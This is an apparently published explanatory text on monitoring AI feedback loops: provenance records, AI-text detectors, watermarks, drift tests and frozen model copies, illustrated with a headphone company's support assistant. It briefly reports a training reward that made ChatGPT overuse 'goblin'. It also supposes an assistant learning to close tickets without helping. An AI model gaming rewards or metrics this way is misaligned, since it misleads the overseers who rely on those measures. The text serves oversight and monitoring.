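Selection can also counter bias. Wyllie and colleagues drew more examples than each training batch needed, usually a quarter more, and filled the batch with equal numbers from every combination of group and label, as far as the pool allowed. In the chains of classifiers, this reduced unfairness on three of four image datasets. It failed on the fourth because the generator produced too few faces from most of the seven racial groups to balance the batches. When the generators changed too, the results were less consistent. On one dataset of digits, the method produced more balanced images but less fair classifiers.

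Using equal numbers from each group is also a choice. The models trained on celebrity photos predicted whether a face was attractive. Balancing the batches can bring the rates for men and women closer together, but it preserves the original annotators' idea of attractiveness. Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that no target mix of groups is neutral. Their method draws on algorithmic reparation, which accepts unequal treatment where it makes up for past discrimination. People who reject that aim would choose a different target.

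Political balance raises the same difficulty. The GPT-2 experiment used news articles from 2012 to 2018, balanced according to AllSides, which rates US media with the help of experts from both parties and the public. A company that used these articles as a permanent anchor would hold its model to what Americans considered left, right and centre in those years.

The headphone company faces a choice of this kind when it tries to treat its customers equally. Suppose 30% of complaints in broken English need a human, compared with 20% of the others. If the assistant passes 20% of each group to a human, the rates are equal, but at least a third of the complaints in broken English that need a human stay with the assistant. If it passes on 30% and 20%, everyone who needs a human can get one, but the rates are unequal. The company will train the next model on whichever rule it picks, and customers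 who write in broken English will have no say in that choice unless somebody asks them.

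## Monitoring the data: measuring how much of it the system wrote

A company can judge how much its assistant is shaping the next one only if it knows which documents and tickets the assistant wrote. This is easiest to record when the assistant writes them, because the software that stores the text already has the information, and a year later somebody would have to guess.

### Records made at the time of writing

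For the refund error, the provenance records might look like this:

| Field | Wrong answer in the ticket | Help article drafted from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Support assistant, version 4 | Article tool, version 2 |
| Prompt | The customer's question | An instruction to turn the ticket into an article |
| Retrieved sources | The passage about exchanges | The ticket |
| Human edits | None | An editor shortened the title |

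An editor who doubts the article can follow its record to the ticket, and from there to the passage about exchanges. The refund policy isn't among the sources, which explains the mistake. If version 4 makes this mistake often, the company can list everything else that version wrote. The last field should contain the actual changes, because "edited by a human" could mean that someone checked the facts or only shortened the title.

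A copy should keep the original's provenance record, and a summary should list all its sources. A yes-or-no label isn't enough. Suppose 10% of a company's documents are self-authored, and employees write summaries of five existing documents each, chosen at random. If one self-authored source is enough to label a summary "self-authored", 41% of the summaries get the label. If people then summarise those summaries in the same way, 93% of the new ones get it. Once nearly everything has the label, it no longer helps anyone find an error, but a list of sources still lets them trace the error to the document where it began.

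Records of a text's origin get lost when someone pastes an answer into an email, exports an article as a PDF, has it translated or moves the help centre to new software. On the public web, they mostly survive by accident. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, looked for machine translations among web pages that Google could use to train its translation system. They searched the pages' source code for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. Among content paired with English, the share that came from such plug-ins was highest for Tagalog (50.6%), Hindi (44.5%) and Galician (41.9%). These figures cover only the paired pages, not everything online in those languages. The search missed any translation that someone had pasted in by hand.

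### Three shares to track

With records in place, the headphone company can count how often self-authored text appears at each stage. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 documents are self-authored. In one month, 2,000 searches return five passages each, and 2,500 of these 10,000 passages are self-authored. The answers contain 4,000 citations, of which 1,600 point to self-authored text.

| Stage | Calculation | Self-authored share |
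|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Retrieved results | 2,500 / 10,000 | 25% |
| Citations | 1,600 / 4,000 | 40% |

The retriever multiplies the share by five and the model by another 1.6, so the company should look at its retriever first. The three figures can also change independently; for example, deleting system-written articles that the retriever never returns lowers the share in the corpus without changing the other two. Yu and colleagues found a similar rise from stage to stage when machine-written pages made up a third of their pool.

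The share in the corpus is the easiest to compute and the most misleading. In the loop from *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, Huang and colleagues saw machine text take over the search results while it made up only about 0.1% of the corpus. An average over all searches can also hide topics where machine text dominates, so the company should compute the shares by topic as well. An average of 25% could mean that the system wrote nearly every result about refunds and hardly any about batteries.

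For retraining, the company needs to know what fraction of each new batch of examples came from the model. This fraction is one of the quantities that determine the upper bound on bias amplification in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem.

### What a detector's flag is worth

If a company has no records of which documents its system wrote, it can try an AI-text detector. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. Both kinds give each document a score and flag those that score above a threshold.

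Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, 500 of them machine-written. The detector wrongly flags 7% of the human-written documents and catches 90% of the machine-written ones.

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 9,500 | 665 |
| Machine-written | 500 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,115 |

Only 40% of the flags are correct. A company that deleted every flagged document would lose 665 human texts to remove 450 machine-written ones. Catching all 500 machine-written documents would raise that share only to 43%, because the many human documents would still produce 665 false flags. A false-positive rate of 0.2% would cut the false flags to 19 and make 96% of all flags correct.

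Counting flags also overstates the machine-written share, at 11.2% instead of 5%. If the company knows the detector's error rates, it can correct for them:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}=\frac{11.15-7}{90-7}=5\%$$

But detectors' error rates vary with the kind of text. If the false-positive rate on this company's documents were 9%, the same correction would give 7.3%. The company should therefore measure the rate on its own documents from before it introduced the assistant.

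### Ten rounds with a detector in the loop

The 7% comes from an off-the-shelf detector that Huang and colleagues added to their ten-round loop. For each question, the search returned 100 passages, the detector removed those it classed as machine-written, and the five best remaining passages went into the prompt. The researchers compared this detector with two versions they trained, each on 30,000 human-written and 30,000 machine-written passages. For the fine-tuned version, a model wrote the machine-written passages directly from questions. For the loop-trained version, the model first added text to the corpus and then wrote new passages from those it retrieved there, so its sources could include machine-written text.

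| Detector | Human share of top 20, round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Exact match, round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 57.2% | 16.3% | 64.4% | 60.4% |
| Off-the-shelf | 91.8% | 63.9% | 56.4% | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 97.5% | 89.2% | 73.7% | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Loop-trained | 98.9% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 64.2% | 63.4% |

The results contained far more human text with the off-the-shelf detector than with no detector, yet the answers were slightly worse. In the first round, every passage was human-written, so the detector could only do harm, and it lowered accuracy by two points. A rising share of human text therefore doesn't prove that a filter is improving the answers.

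The fine-tuned detector had a false-positive rate of only about 0.2%, but its catch rate for answers based on retrieved passages fell from 98.9% in the first round to 86.0% in the tenth as the models reused text. It still caught 99.9% of the answers that models wrote from memory. Early machine text was clearly more predictable than human text. Later text drew on a mixture of human and machine-written passages, and its predictability became closer to that of human writing. In the retraining experiment with OPT-125m, by contrast, text became more predictable over the generations. That experiment changed the model's weights every round, whereas this one changed only the passages in the prompt.

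The loop-trained detector still performed well because it had seen such mixed text in training. However, its training passages came from the same four writing methods as the test passages, and a company can't expect to know how the contaminating text in its own data was written. The results were also sensitive to which round the training text came from. When the researchers trained a detector on text from one round later, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of human passages, and the human share after ten rounds was 84.4%.

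Even a perfect detector would remove correct machine-written answers along with false ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that future systems could check the removed passages and show users the correct ones without adding them to the prompt. Such a detector also doesn't identify which model wrote a passage, so a company can't use it to separate its assistant's text from everyone else's.

### Marking the system's own text

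A watermark can make that distinction. It is a statistical pattern that a system puts into its output so that its owner can recognise the text later. Venugopal and colleagues designed theirs to stop Google's translation system from learning its own earlier errors from the web. It works in four steps:

1. The system produces 100 possible translations of a sentence.
2. A secret function turns each of them into a string of ones and zeros that looks random.
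3. The system publishes a translation that is nearly as good as the best one but has more ones.
4. To test a document later, Google applies the same function and counts the ones. Other people's text should have about 50%.

The probability of a document yielding at least 550 ones out of 1,000 by chance is about 0.09%. For at least 55 out of 100 it is 18%, so the test needs a fair amount of text. The test detected 85% of the marked French text and over 90% of the marked Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and the marking slightly reduced translation quality.

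In this version, changing one word changes the code for the whole sentence. Venugopal and colleagues also tried applying the function to overlapping sequences of three to five words, so that an edit affects only the sequences that contain it. That lowered recognition of French to 77% and wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 7.5% of unmarked text, depending on the language. A developer with billions of web pages can discard that much human text and still have enough, but a company with 1,000 help articles probably can't.

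Watermarks for language models usually act on single tokens. In a common method, the previous two tokens and a secret key determine a "green" list containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours tokens from that list. Marked text therefore contains more green tokens than the roughly 25% found in unmarked text.

Such a mark can survive training. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, had one Llama model write 100,000 marked and unmarked examples of instructions with answers, then trained an older Llama model on different mixtures of them. To test the trained model, they gave it new marked text and checked whether it tended to predict green tokens. When 5% of the training data carried the mark, the probability of seeing such a strong tendency by chance was below 1 in 100,000. That test requires access to the model's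 probabilities. When they could see only the model's answers, they needed a marked share of about 10%. When they had copies of the marked texts that might have been used in training, 1% was enough with or without access to the probabilities.

The test is easy to get wrong. When the researchers also counted word sequences that the model could have copied from a marked prompt, the test falsely detected the watermark, with near certainty, in a model that had never trained on marked text. Further training on human text also weakens the trace. With a marked share of 10%, this training raised the probability of a chance result from 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup>, which is still very strong evidence.

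Paraphrase does more damage because the green list depends on neighbouring words. For a token to count towards the mark, it and the two before it must all survive. If a rewrite keeps each word with 90% probability, 0.9³ = 73% of these triples survive, and the test needs about twice as much text. If it keeps half the words, 12.5% survive, and the test needs 64 times as much:

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.5^3}\right)^2=64$$

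Sander and colleagues' watermark was recognisable in about 100 tokens, so a text rewritten this heavily would have to be about 6,400 tokens long for the watermark to be detected. That estimate is somewhat high, since real rewrites often leave whole phrases intact. But a single reworded help article would probably still go undetected, though a large collection of them might not.

A watermark can also appear in text from a different system. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a model can learn to write watermarked text by itself, though it loses the ability when fine-tuned on normal text. An outsider could train a model this way to produce harmful text that appears to come from someone else's system. A company that uses another firm's model often can't add a watermark, because only the firm that runs the model controls how it picks tokens.

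### Estimating a share without judging each document

A company can estimate how much of a collection is machine-written without classifying each document. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated the share from word frequencies in peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. In reviews for ICLR 2024, an AI conference, "meticulous" appeared in sentences 34.7 times as often as before and "commendable" 9.8 times as often.

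A simplified version uses one word. Suppose the word appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 1.9% of the sentences in a new collection, about 10% of the collection's sentences are machine-written, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. Any particular sentence with the word could still have been written by a person.

Liang and colleagues did this for all adjectives at once. They computed how probable each sentence's adjectives are in human text (*P*) and in machine text (*Q*), then looked for the share α that makes the whole collection most probable:

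$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \log\big((1-\alpha)\,P(x_i)+\alpha\,Q(x_i)\big)$$

*P* came from reviews written before ChatGPT, and *Q* came from reviews a model wrote under the same instructions. On mixtures with a known machine share, the estimate was off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The best detector in the comparison was off by up to 11.2 points.

For ICLR, the estimate rose from 1.6% just before ChatGPT's release to 10.6% a year later. Hardly anyone could have used a language model for the earlier reviews, so the 1.6% is probably the method's error. Using ChatGPT to correct typos barely changed the estimate, but using it to expand a reviewer's notes into full paragraphs raised it. The method therefore also counts text that a model wrote from a person's claims.

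The headphone company could use its old help articles for *P* and have its assistant write articles on the same topics for *Q*. The estimate can go wrong if the human writers change, because a new team may use different adjectives. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) addresses this by using separate reference texts for each country and field, and by running the method on papers from 2021 as a control. Newer models may also use different words. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reuses ready-made frequencies from computer science abstracts published before November 2023, which saves work but may not suit text from later models. The method doesn't identify individual documents, so a company that finds a share of 10% still has to work out which ones to check.

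### Two warning scores from 2026

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for screening a collection before training on it. It combines three statistics, all measured against a sample of text known to be human:

- **Variety of vocabulary**, which falls when a text repeats the same words.
- **Rare phrases**, which become scarcer in machine text.
- **Disagreement between three small language models** about how predictable a text is, which tends to be lower for machine text.

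The score is the distance between the new collection and the human sample on these three measures, adjusted for how much the measures normally vary together.

The tests so far are too small to show whether the score works. Myakala and colleagues tested whether it rises with contamination, using collections of 20 documents built from a handful of handwritten sentences and repetitive templates. The score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true machine-written share, but vocabulary alone reached 0.97. On real output from four small models, the score had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.97, based on 12 human-written and 12 machine-written documents per model.

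The most useful result concerns the alarm threshold, which the researchers set to aim for a false-positive rate of 5%. When they set it using the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the rate was 21% for legal, clinical and encyclopaedic text. When they used 100 separate documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% for every type of text. But most of these documents came from templates, and the study left out non-native writers and plain-language text, whose limited vocabulary may look artificial. At the headphone company, the score might flag tickets from customers who write in broken English, which are already too scarce in the next model's training data.

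SynthSentry hasn't yet given an early warning of harm. None of its test data came from a feedback loop, and its one training experiment showed no harm from contamination, so there was nothing for the score to predict. When Myakala and colleagues removed the highest-scoring three quarters of a collection that was 70% contaminated, they began to lose human-written documents too. Their software records the threshold, the reference sample and the role of the person who approved each decision, so that somebody can later find out why a document was removed.

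Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, did test their score in a loop. It measures how varied a model's output is, and that output is the next model's training data. After each round, the model answers the same set of prompts, and another program turns every answer into a vector of 384 numbers. The score adds up the logarithms of the answers' spread in 384 independent directions:

$$\log\det G=\sum_{j=1}^{384}\log\lambda_j$$

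*G* is a matrix computed from the vectors, and λ<sub>*j*</sub> is the spread in direction *j*, adjusted for the number of answers. If the answers become more alike, some of the λ's shrink and the score falls.

Gu and colleagues trained OPT-125m for 50 rounds. Each model trained only on text that its predecessor had generated, using about 1,000 short passages of software documentation as prompts. In one run they restarted from the base model every round, and in the other they continued from the previous round's weights. The table shows the change in the score since the start.

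| Round | Restarting | Carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 8 | −159 | −483 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

Dividing the score by 384 gives the average change per direction. A score of −151 means the typical spread fell to about two thirds of its original value, and −1,537 means it fell to less than 2%.

The score changed in the first round, but it didn't distinguish the mild decline from the severe one until round seven, still well before the sharp drop around round 20. With monthly updates, that would be a warning after seven months. In the run that continued, the score then recovered from −656 in round 11 to −266 in round 16, and a company might have concluded that the problem had solved itself. A more cautious version of the score didn't help, because it hardly moved for 18 rounds and then jumped in the wrong direction.

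Gu and colleagues argue that their score can give earlier warning than measures of repetition. In the run that carried on, the score fell before repeated phrases became common. In the other run, the share of distinct two-word sequences followed the score closely (a correlation of 0.93), so counting distinct word pairs would have been almost as informative. Neither run included human data, so the experiment doesn't establish what a healthy loop looks like or how often the score would raise a false alarm.

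### A human text with the model's claim

These methods trace or measure text, so they can miss an error that someone restates in new words. Suppose an employee at the headphone company reads the false help article, remembers the 30 days, and later writes a refund guide in her own words. The provenance record correctly names her as the author, and a detector correctly classes the guide as human-written. The guide has no watermark, and its adjectives are her own. If she had pasted the article into the guide, at least some of these checks could have caught the copied text.

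The company's figures even improve if her guide replaces the assistant's article. The self-authored share of the corpus falls from 5% to 4.9%, and the self-authored shares of retrieved results and citations fall further. If both stay online, they look like two independent sources for the same rule. A record of what she had read might reveal the connection, but few people record where they learned a fact. Somebody has to compare her guide with the refund policy to find the error.

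## Monitoring the behaviour: detecting slow change in a deployed model

The refund guide that the employee wrote from memory passes every check on where text comes from, but customers who rely on it get the wrong answer. To catch such an error, the company has to test what its assistant tells people. This is difficult because a feedback loop tends to change the answers slowly, and ordinary tests work best on sudden failures.

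### Why a dashboard can look normal

Most dashboards show averages, and an average barely moves when a problem affects few requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on August 5, 2025 and sent 0.8% of the requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. If accuracy on those requests had dropped from 90% to 70% (invented figures), overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points. A later change raised the affected share to 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations still missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints led to the investigation. This was an infrastructure bug, not a feedback loop, but a loop that affects only refund questions would be just as easy to overlook.

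Average accuracy can also hold steady while the evidence behind the answers gets worse, as happened when Chen and colleagues simulated ten rounds of write-back.

Comparing each release only with the previous one hides slow decline. An assistant whose test score falls by 0.2 points a week loses 0.8 points between releases four weeks apart and more than 10 points in a year. A company that blocks any release scoring more than one point below the previous one would block none of these releases, apart from chance fluctuations in the score.

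Many companies have a language model judge their assistant's answers, often the same model that wrote them, and this judge may also distort the scores. According to *UDA* (2025), some judges overrate their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, and others underrate theirs by up to 38%. A company that switches judges can therefore see its scores jump or drop even if its assistant hasn't changed.

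No agreed method exists for avoiding these problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists difficulties collected from three workshops and 87 papers. They include detecting drift, the lack of reliable correct answers to test against, the cost of tracking a system for a long time, and too little research on feedback loops between people and AI. The paper uses "feedback loops" mainly for the ways users and systems influence each other, so the term covers contamination of a corpus or training set only in part, if at all.

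### A test set outside the loop

A reference test set, with answers checked by people, gives the company a fixed standard as long as it stays out of the corpus and the training data. It can easily end up in both, because running the test creates conversations that look like tickets. Unless the company labels them as tests, its article tool may turn them into help articles, and next month's fine-tuning may include them.

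A random sample of 500 questions would contain about 25 from customers who write in broken English. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for those 25 is 6 points, so the company could detect a fall to 60% but not the first few points of the decline. If it instead tests 250 questions from these customers and 250 from everyone else, the standard error for each group is 1.9 points. The company must then weight each group by its real share to calculate the overall average, which raises that average's standard error from 1.3 points to 1.8.

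Rare questions need the same treatment. If 0.2% of questions are about hearing aids, a random sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none. The company should add a few dozen and report their results separately, since they would hardly affect the average.

The test should also record what the retriever returned. Chen and colleagues tracked the rank of the first correct human-written passage, and it fell over the rounds even on questions the system answered correctly. Such retrieval measures can reveal changes that don't show up in answer accuracy, and they are among the few monitoring measures that researchers have tried on a simulated loop.

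A reference test set can't reveal errors on topics it doesn't cover. It also goes out of date. If the headphone company changes its refund period, somebody has to update the test.

### How long a slow decline goes unnoticed

Suppose the company asks 500 new questions every week. Accuracy starts at 90% and falls by 0.2 points a week. The standard error of one week's result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{500}}\approx 1.34\text{ points}$$

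A common rule is to raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors, here 4 points, below the starting value. The assistant's true accuracy reaches that limit after about 20 weeks.

The rule is slow because it judges each week alone and ignores that the last ten results were all slightly low. A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds the shortfalls up:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\frac{90-a_t}{1.34}-0.5\right)$$

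Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the accuracy in week *t*, in per cent. The allowance of 0.5 standard errors keeps small random dips from increasing *S*, and the maximum prevents good weeks from offsetting later declines. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds 5. If every result lay exactly on the declining trend, *S* would start to rise in week 4, reach 2.0 in week 8 and 4.9 in week 11, and pass 5 in week 12.

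Real results scatter around the trend, so either alarm can go off early by chance. Allowing for this, the three-standard-error rule takes about 14 weeks on average to raise an alarm and the CUSUM takes 10 or 11, so the CUSUM's advantage is closer to three weeks than to eight.

Lowering the limit speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. The figures in the last column hold if accuracy stays at 90% and chance errors follow a bell curve.

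| Rule | Trend reaches the limit | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard errors | 20 weeks | 14 years |
| Two standard errors | 13 weeks | 10 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 12 weeks | 18 years |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 11 weeks | 6.5 years |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 10 weeks | 2.3 years |

A single CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every eighteen years, but a company that runs a separate one for each of 20 topics can expect a false alarm about every 11 months. The assumed starting accuracy also has to be right. If the company assumed a higher figure but true accuracy was 89% all along, the sum grows by about a quarter of a standard error a week and reaches the alarm threshold of 5 in about 20 weeks, although nothing has changed. The company should therefore measure its starting accuracy on several thousand questions.

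It can gain more by asking the same 500 questions every week. Most of the 1.34 points comes from the luck of the draw, since some weeks' questions are harder than others. Say the assistant always gets 440 of the fixed questions right and 40 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Only those 20 vary, and the standard error falls to

$$\frac{\sqrt{20\times 0.25}}{500}\approx 0.45\text{ points}$$

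The trend now reaches the three-standard-error limit after 7 weeks instead of 20, and the CUSUM's threshold after 6 instead of 12. But the result applies only to those 500 questions. Employees may tune the assistant to them, and the risk that they leak into the training data grows with every run. A smaller batch of fresh questions, asked less often, would show whether the fixed set still represents what customers ask.

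### Tests that remain valid under constant checking

Ordinary significance tests assume that somebody looks at the data once. A company that tests a fresh sample every week, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that anyone can check as often as they like. It has three steps:

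1. Before deployment, estimate the model's error rate on labelled examples and compute an upper bound, *U*, that allows for sampling error.
2. After deployment, compute a lower bound, *L<sub>t</sub>*, on the average error rate so far, and update it with each new labelled example. The bound is wide enough to hold at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance ε that the company has chosen:

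$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

The chance that the test ever raises a false alarm stays below a limit set in advance, however long it runs. A CUSUM has no such limit and will eventually raise a false alarm. The test also ignores harmless changes. In an experiment with handwritten digits, it consistently raised the alarm when the digits were off-centre, which made the classifier fail, but not for distortions that left accuracy nearly unchanged.

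Slow drift takes longer to detect this way because the lower bound applies to the average error since deployment, which includes the good early weeks. After *t* weeks of the decline above, accuracy is down by 0.2*t* points, but the average since launch is down by only 0.1(*t* + 1). Podkopaev and Ramdas's upper bound, based on 1,000 labelled examples, was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a margin of that size and no tolerance, the assistant's average would not cross the limit until week 25, and the width of the lower bound would add more weeks.

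One remedy is to start a new test every week and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) takes a related approach and shows that the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows. This is reassuring for sudden failures, but much less so for slow contamination.

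CUSUM and these sequential tests come from general work on drift. The experiments by Podkopaev and Ramdas included gradual changes, but the monitored model never caused them. In a feedback loop, the model can cause such changes, and the labels may change along with it. A test that tracks "resolved" tickets would raise no alarm while the assistant learned to close tickets without helping anyone.

### Stretching a few human labels

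Having people check 500 answers a week is expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model judge most of the answers and use a few human labels to correct the judge:

$$\text{error}=\text{judge's rate on unchecked answers}+(\text{true rate}-\text{judge's rate})\text{ on checked answers}$$

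For example, suppose a judge model marks 3% of 1,500 answers as wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 10 wrong, while the judge marks only 4 of those 100 as wrong. The judge's error rate is 6 percentage points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 3 + 6 = 9%. The correction works even if the judge is the deployed model itself, provided that people label a random sample correctly. A judge that shares the deployed model's mistakes makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

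Adding an AI judge sped up detection only modestly. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small Qwen model and gave it harder questions from step 200 onwards, with one human label and 15 answers graded by the judge at each step. The true error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone and at about step 500 with the judge added. The best version, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge and adjusted how much to rely on it, raised the alarm at step 450. These delays are long given that the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The harder questions came from outside the system, so this did not test a feedback loop either.

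### Frozen copies

An alarm doesn't tell the company whether the weights or the corpus changed the answers. To find out, it can keep a copy of each from before the assistant's launch and run the same questions on all four combinations. For questions about refunds and returns, the accuracy might be:

| | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 84% |
| New model | 88% | 78% |

The new corpus alone lowers the score by 6 points and the new model alone by 2, but together they lower it by 12. The extra 4 points are lost only when the new model uses the new corpus, perhaps because fine-tuning on tickets that cite the false article trained it to rely on such articles. Repairing only the corpus or only the model would leave part of the loss. If the company had used a frozen corpus from last month, it might have found no difference, because that corpus would already contain the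 false article.

The company should score all four runs against answers checked by people. If it used the old model's answers as the standard, it would count every correction as an error. It should also freeze the retriever and the prompt instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tool in March and April 2026. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to show a general, inconsistent decline. One change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They reverted the instruction four days after its release.

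A company that rents a model may not be able to freeze it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can change a model's weights or safety rules while its name and address stay the same. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4 in March 2023, when developers noticed changes in its coding style and handling of instructions, though OpenAI had announced no update and no monitoring alert had gone off.

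In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to check whether a model accessed through an API has changed. They send it the letter "x", request a one-token reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods based on the model's answers.

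They checked 189 model services hourly for over four months and found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, a little more than one per service a year. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway return the probabilities the test requires. The test doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and it can't detect write-back, which changes the corpus but not the model.

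Few experiments on feedback loops have run all four combinations. Most changed either the corpus or the weights and held the other fixed, so the case for the four-way comparison comes more from standard experimental design than from evidence about loops.

### Asking the same question many times

Measuring accuracy can't detect a loss of variety among reasonable answers. To detect that loss, the company has to ask the same question repeatedly and compare the replies, as Druck and Smith did in every round of their simulations. Besides checking for collapse, they counted the different names and words and looked at whether the names came in the same order. In their largest experiment, the share of pairs of answers with essentially the same meaning rose from 22% to 89%.

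Such a measure can give early warning. When a single self-authored article replaced one of the references, the share of collapsed questions rose from 21% to 51% among those that don't ask for a list. The high starting share shows that some questions get near-identical answers even without a loop, so the company needs a comparison, which the frozen copies could provide.

Ten answers are too few to tell whether a rare item has disappeared. An item that normally appears in 10% of answers will be missing from all ten 35% of the time, but from all of 30 answers only 4% of the time.

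Varied answers to the same factual question are a bad sign, and repeated sampling can catch an error before it becomes the most common answer. If the correct answer is "14 days" and the assistant's chance of answering "30 days" rises from 5% to 30%, a test that asks once will probably get "14 days" both before and after the change. In a test that asks 50 times, the number of wrong answers would rise from two or three to about 15.

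Of the five parts of this scheme, repeated sampling has the best evidence from feedback loops, though all of it comes from simulations. But once all the answers agree, the measure is the same whether they agree on 14 days or on 30.

### Statements that the company can trace

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, a change that helped the company trace a feedback loop in its own training. The company noticed the increase only because a safety researcher had seen the word a few times and asked for it to be included in a check of verbal habits. No evaluation had failed, and the increase didn't seem alarming.

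Use of the word "goblin" grew with later models, and OpenAI then broke the counts down by user setting. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. In training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The habit spread to answers without the personality, and some of the models' answers became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI found many uses of the word in that model's fine-tuning data. OpenAI's account doesn't separate how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from reusing the answers.

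A company can create such a tracer on purpose. It copies its whole system into a closed test environment and adds articles about 100 invented accessories, each with one harmless false detail, such as a grey case that holds four spare ear pads. It then runs simulated customers, the article tool and the monthly fine-tuning, and counts how many new documents repeat each detail in any wording.

The useful figure is the average number of new copies that each existing copy produces per round, much like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. At 0.6, the 100 statements lead to 60 new copies in the first round, 36 in the second and about 150 in all before copying stops. At 1.3, the fifth round alone produces about 370. The company can switch off one component at a time to see which keeps the number above 1.

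The simulated customers have to ask about the accessories as often as real customers ask about comparable products, or the number will be too high. The model has no knowledge that contradicts an invented detail, so the result applies better to refund periods than to well-known facts. In the closest published experiment, Chen and colleagues planted a batch of false answers that remained influential for ten rounds. This supports the idea, but the experiment didn't test this kind of count as a monitoring tool.

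### Cases that the model doesn't touch

None of these methods can repair labels that the model has influenced. To get clean labels, people have to handle some cases without the model. The headphone company could give a random 5% of its tickets to employees who don't see the assistant's reply. It could use these tickets to measure how often problems really get solved and to learn what a good answer looks like. At 1,000 tickets a month, the sample would be only 50, so collecting 500 would take ten months. The employees must also work from the official policy rather than the help centre, which would pass the assistant's mistakes on to them.

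*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding a risk score from randomly chosen patients and training the next version on them. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has risks of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. Retraining on everyone would count women protected by aspirin as low-risk. Training only on women who had a score but took no aspirin isn't enough, because the score influenced which women went without it.

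Choosing the number of patients is a trade-off. Say each patient without a score loses one unit of benefit, and each of the others loses 100/*n* units because the next score learned from only *n* patients. For 10,000 patients, the total loss is

$$n+(10{,}000-n)\times\frac{100}{n}$$

This comes to 5,100 units for a group of 200, 1,900 for a group of 1,000, and 5,100 again for a group of 5,000. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total loss grows no faster than the population to the power of two thirds. A hospital network with eight times as many patients would lose at most about four times as much, so the loss per patient falls. The loss per patient would not shrink this way if the network never updated its score, or updated it on patients whom the score had affected.

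On this basis they argue that refusing to withhold the score can be unethical, because everyone then gets an inaccurate score. This argument adds up gains and losses across people, which a doctor may reject. A woman who develops pre-eclampsia without a score gains nothing from the better predictions that later patients receive. A randomised trial is easier to defend, since doctors typically don't know in advance which treatment is better, whereas a hospital has usually adopted a score expecting it to help.

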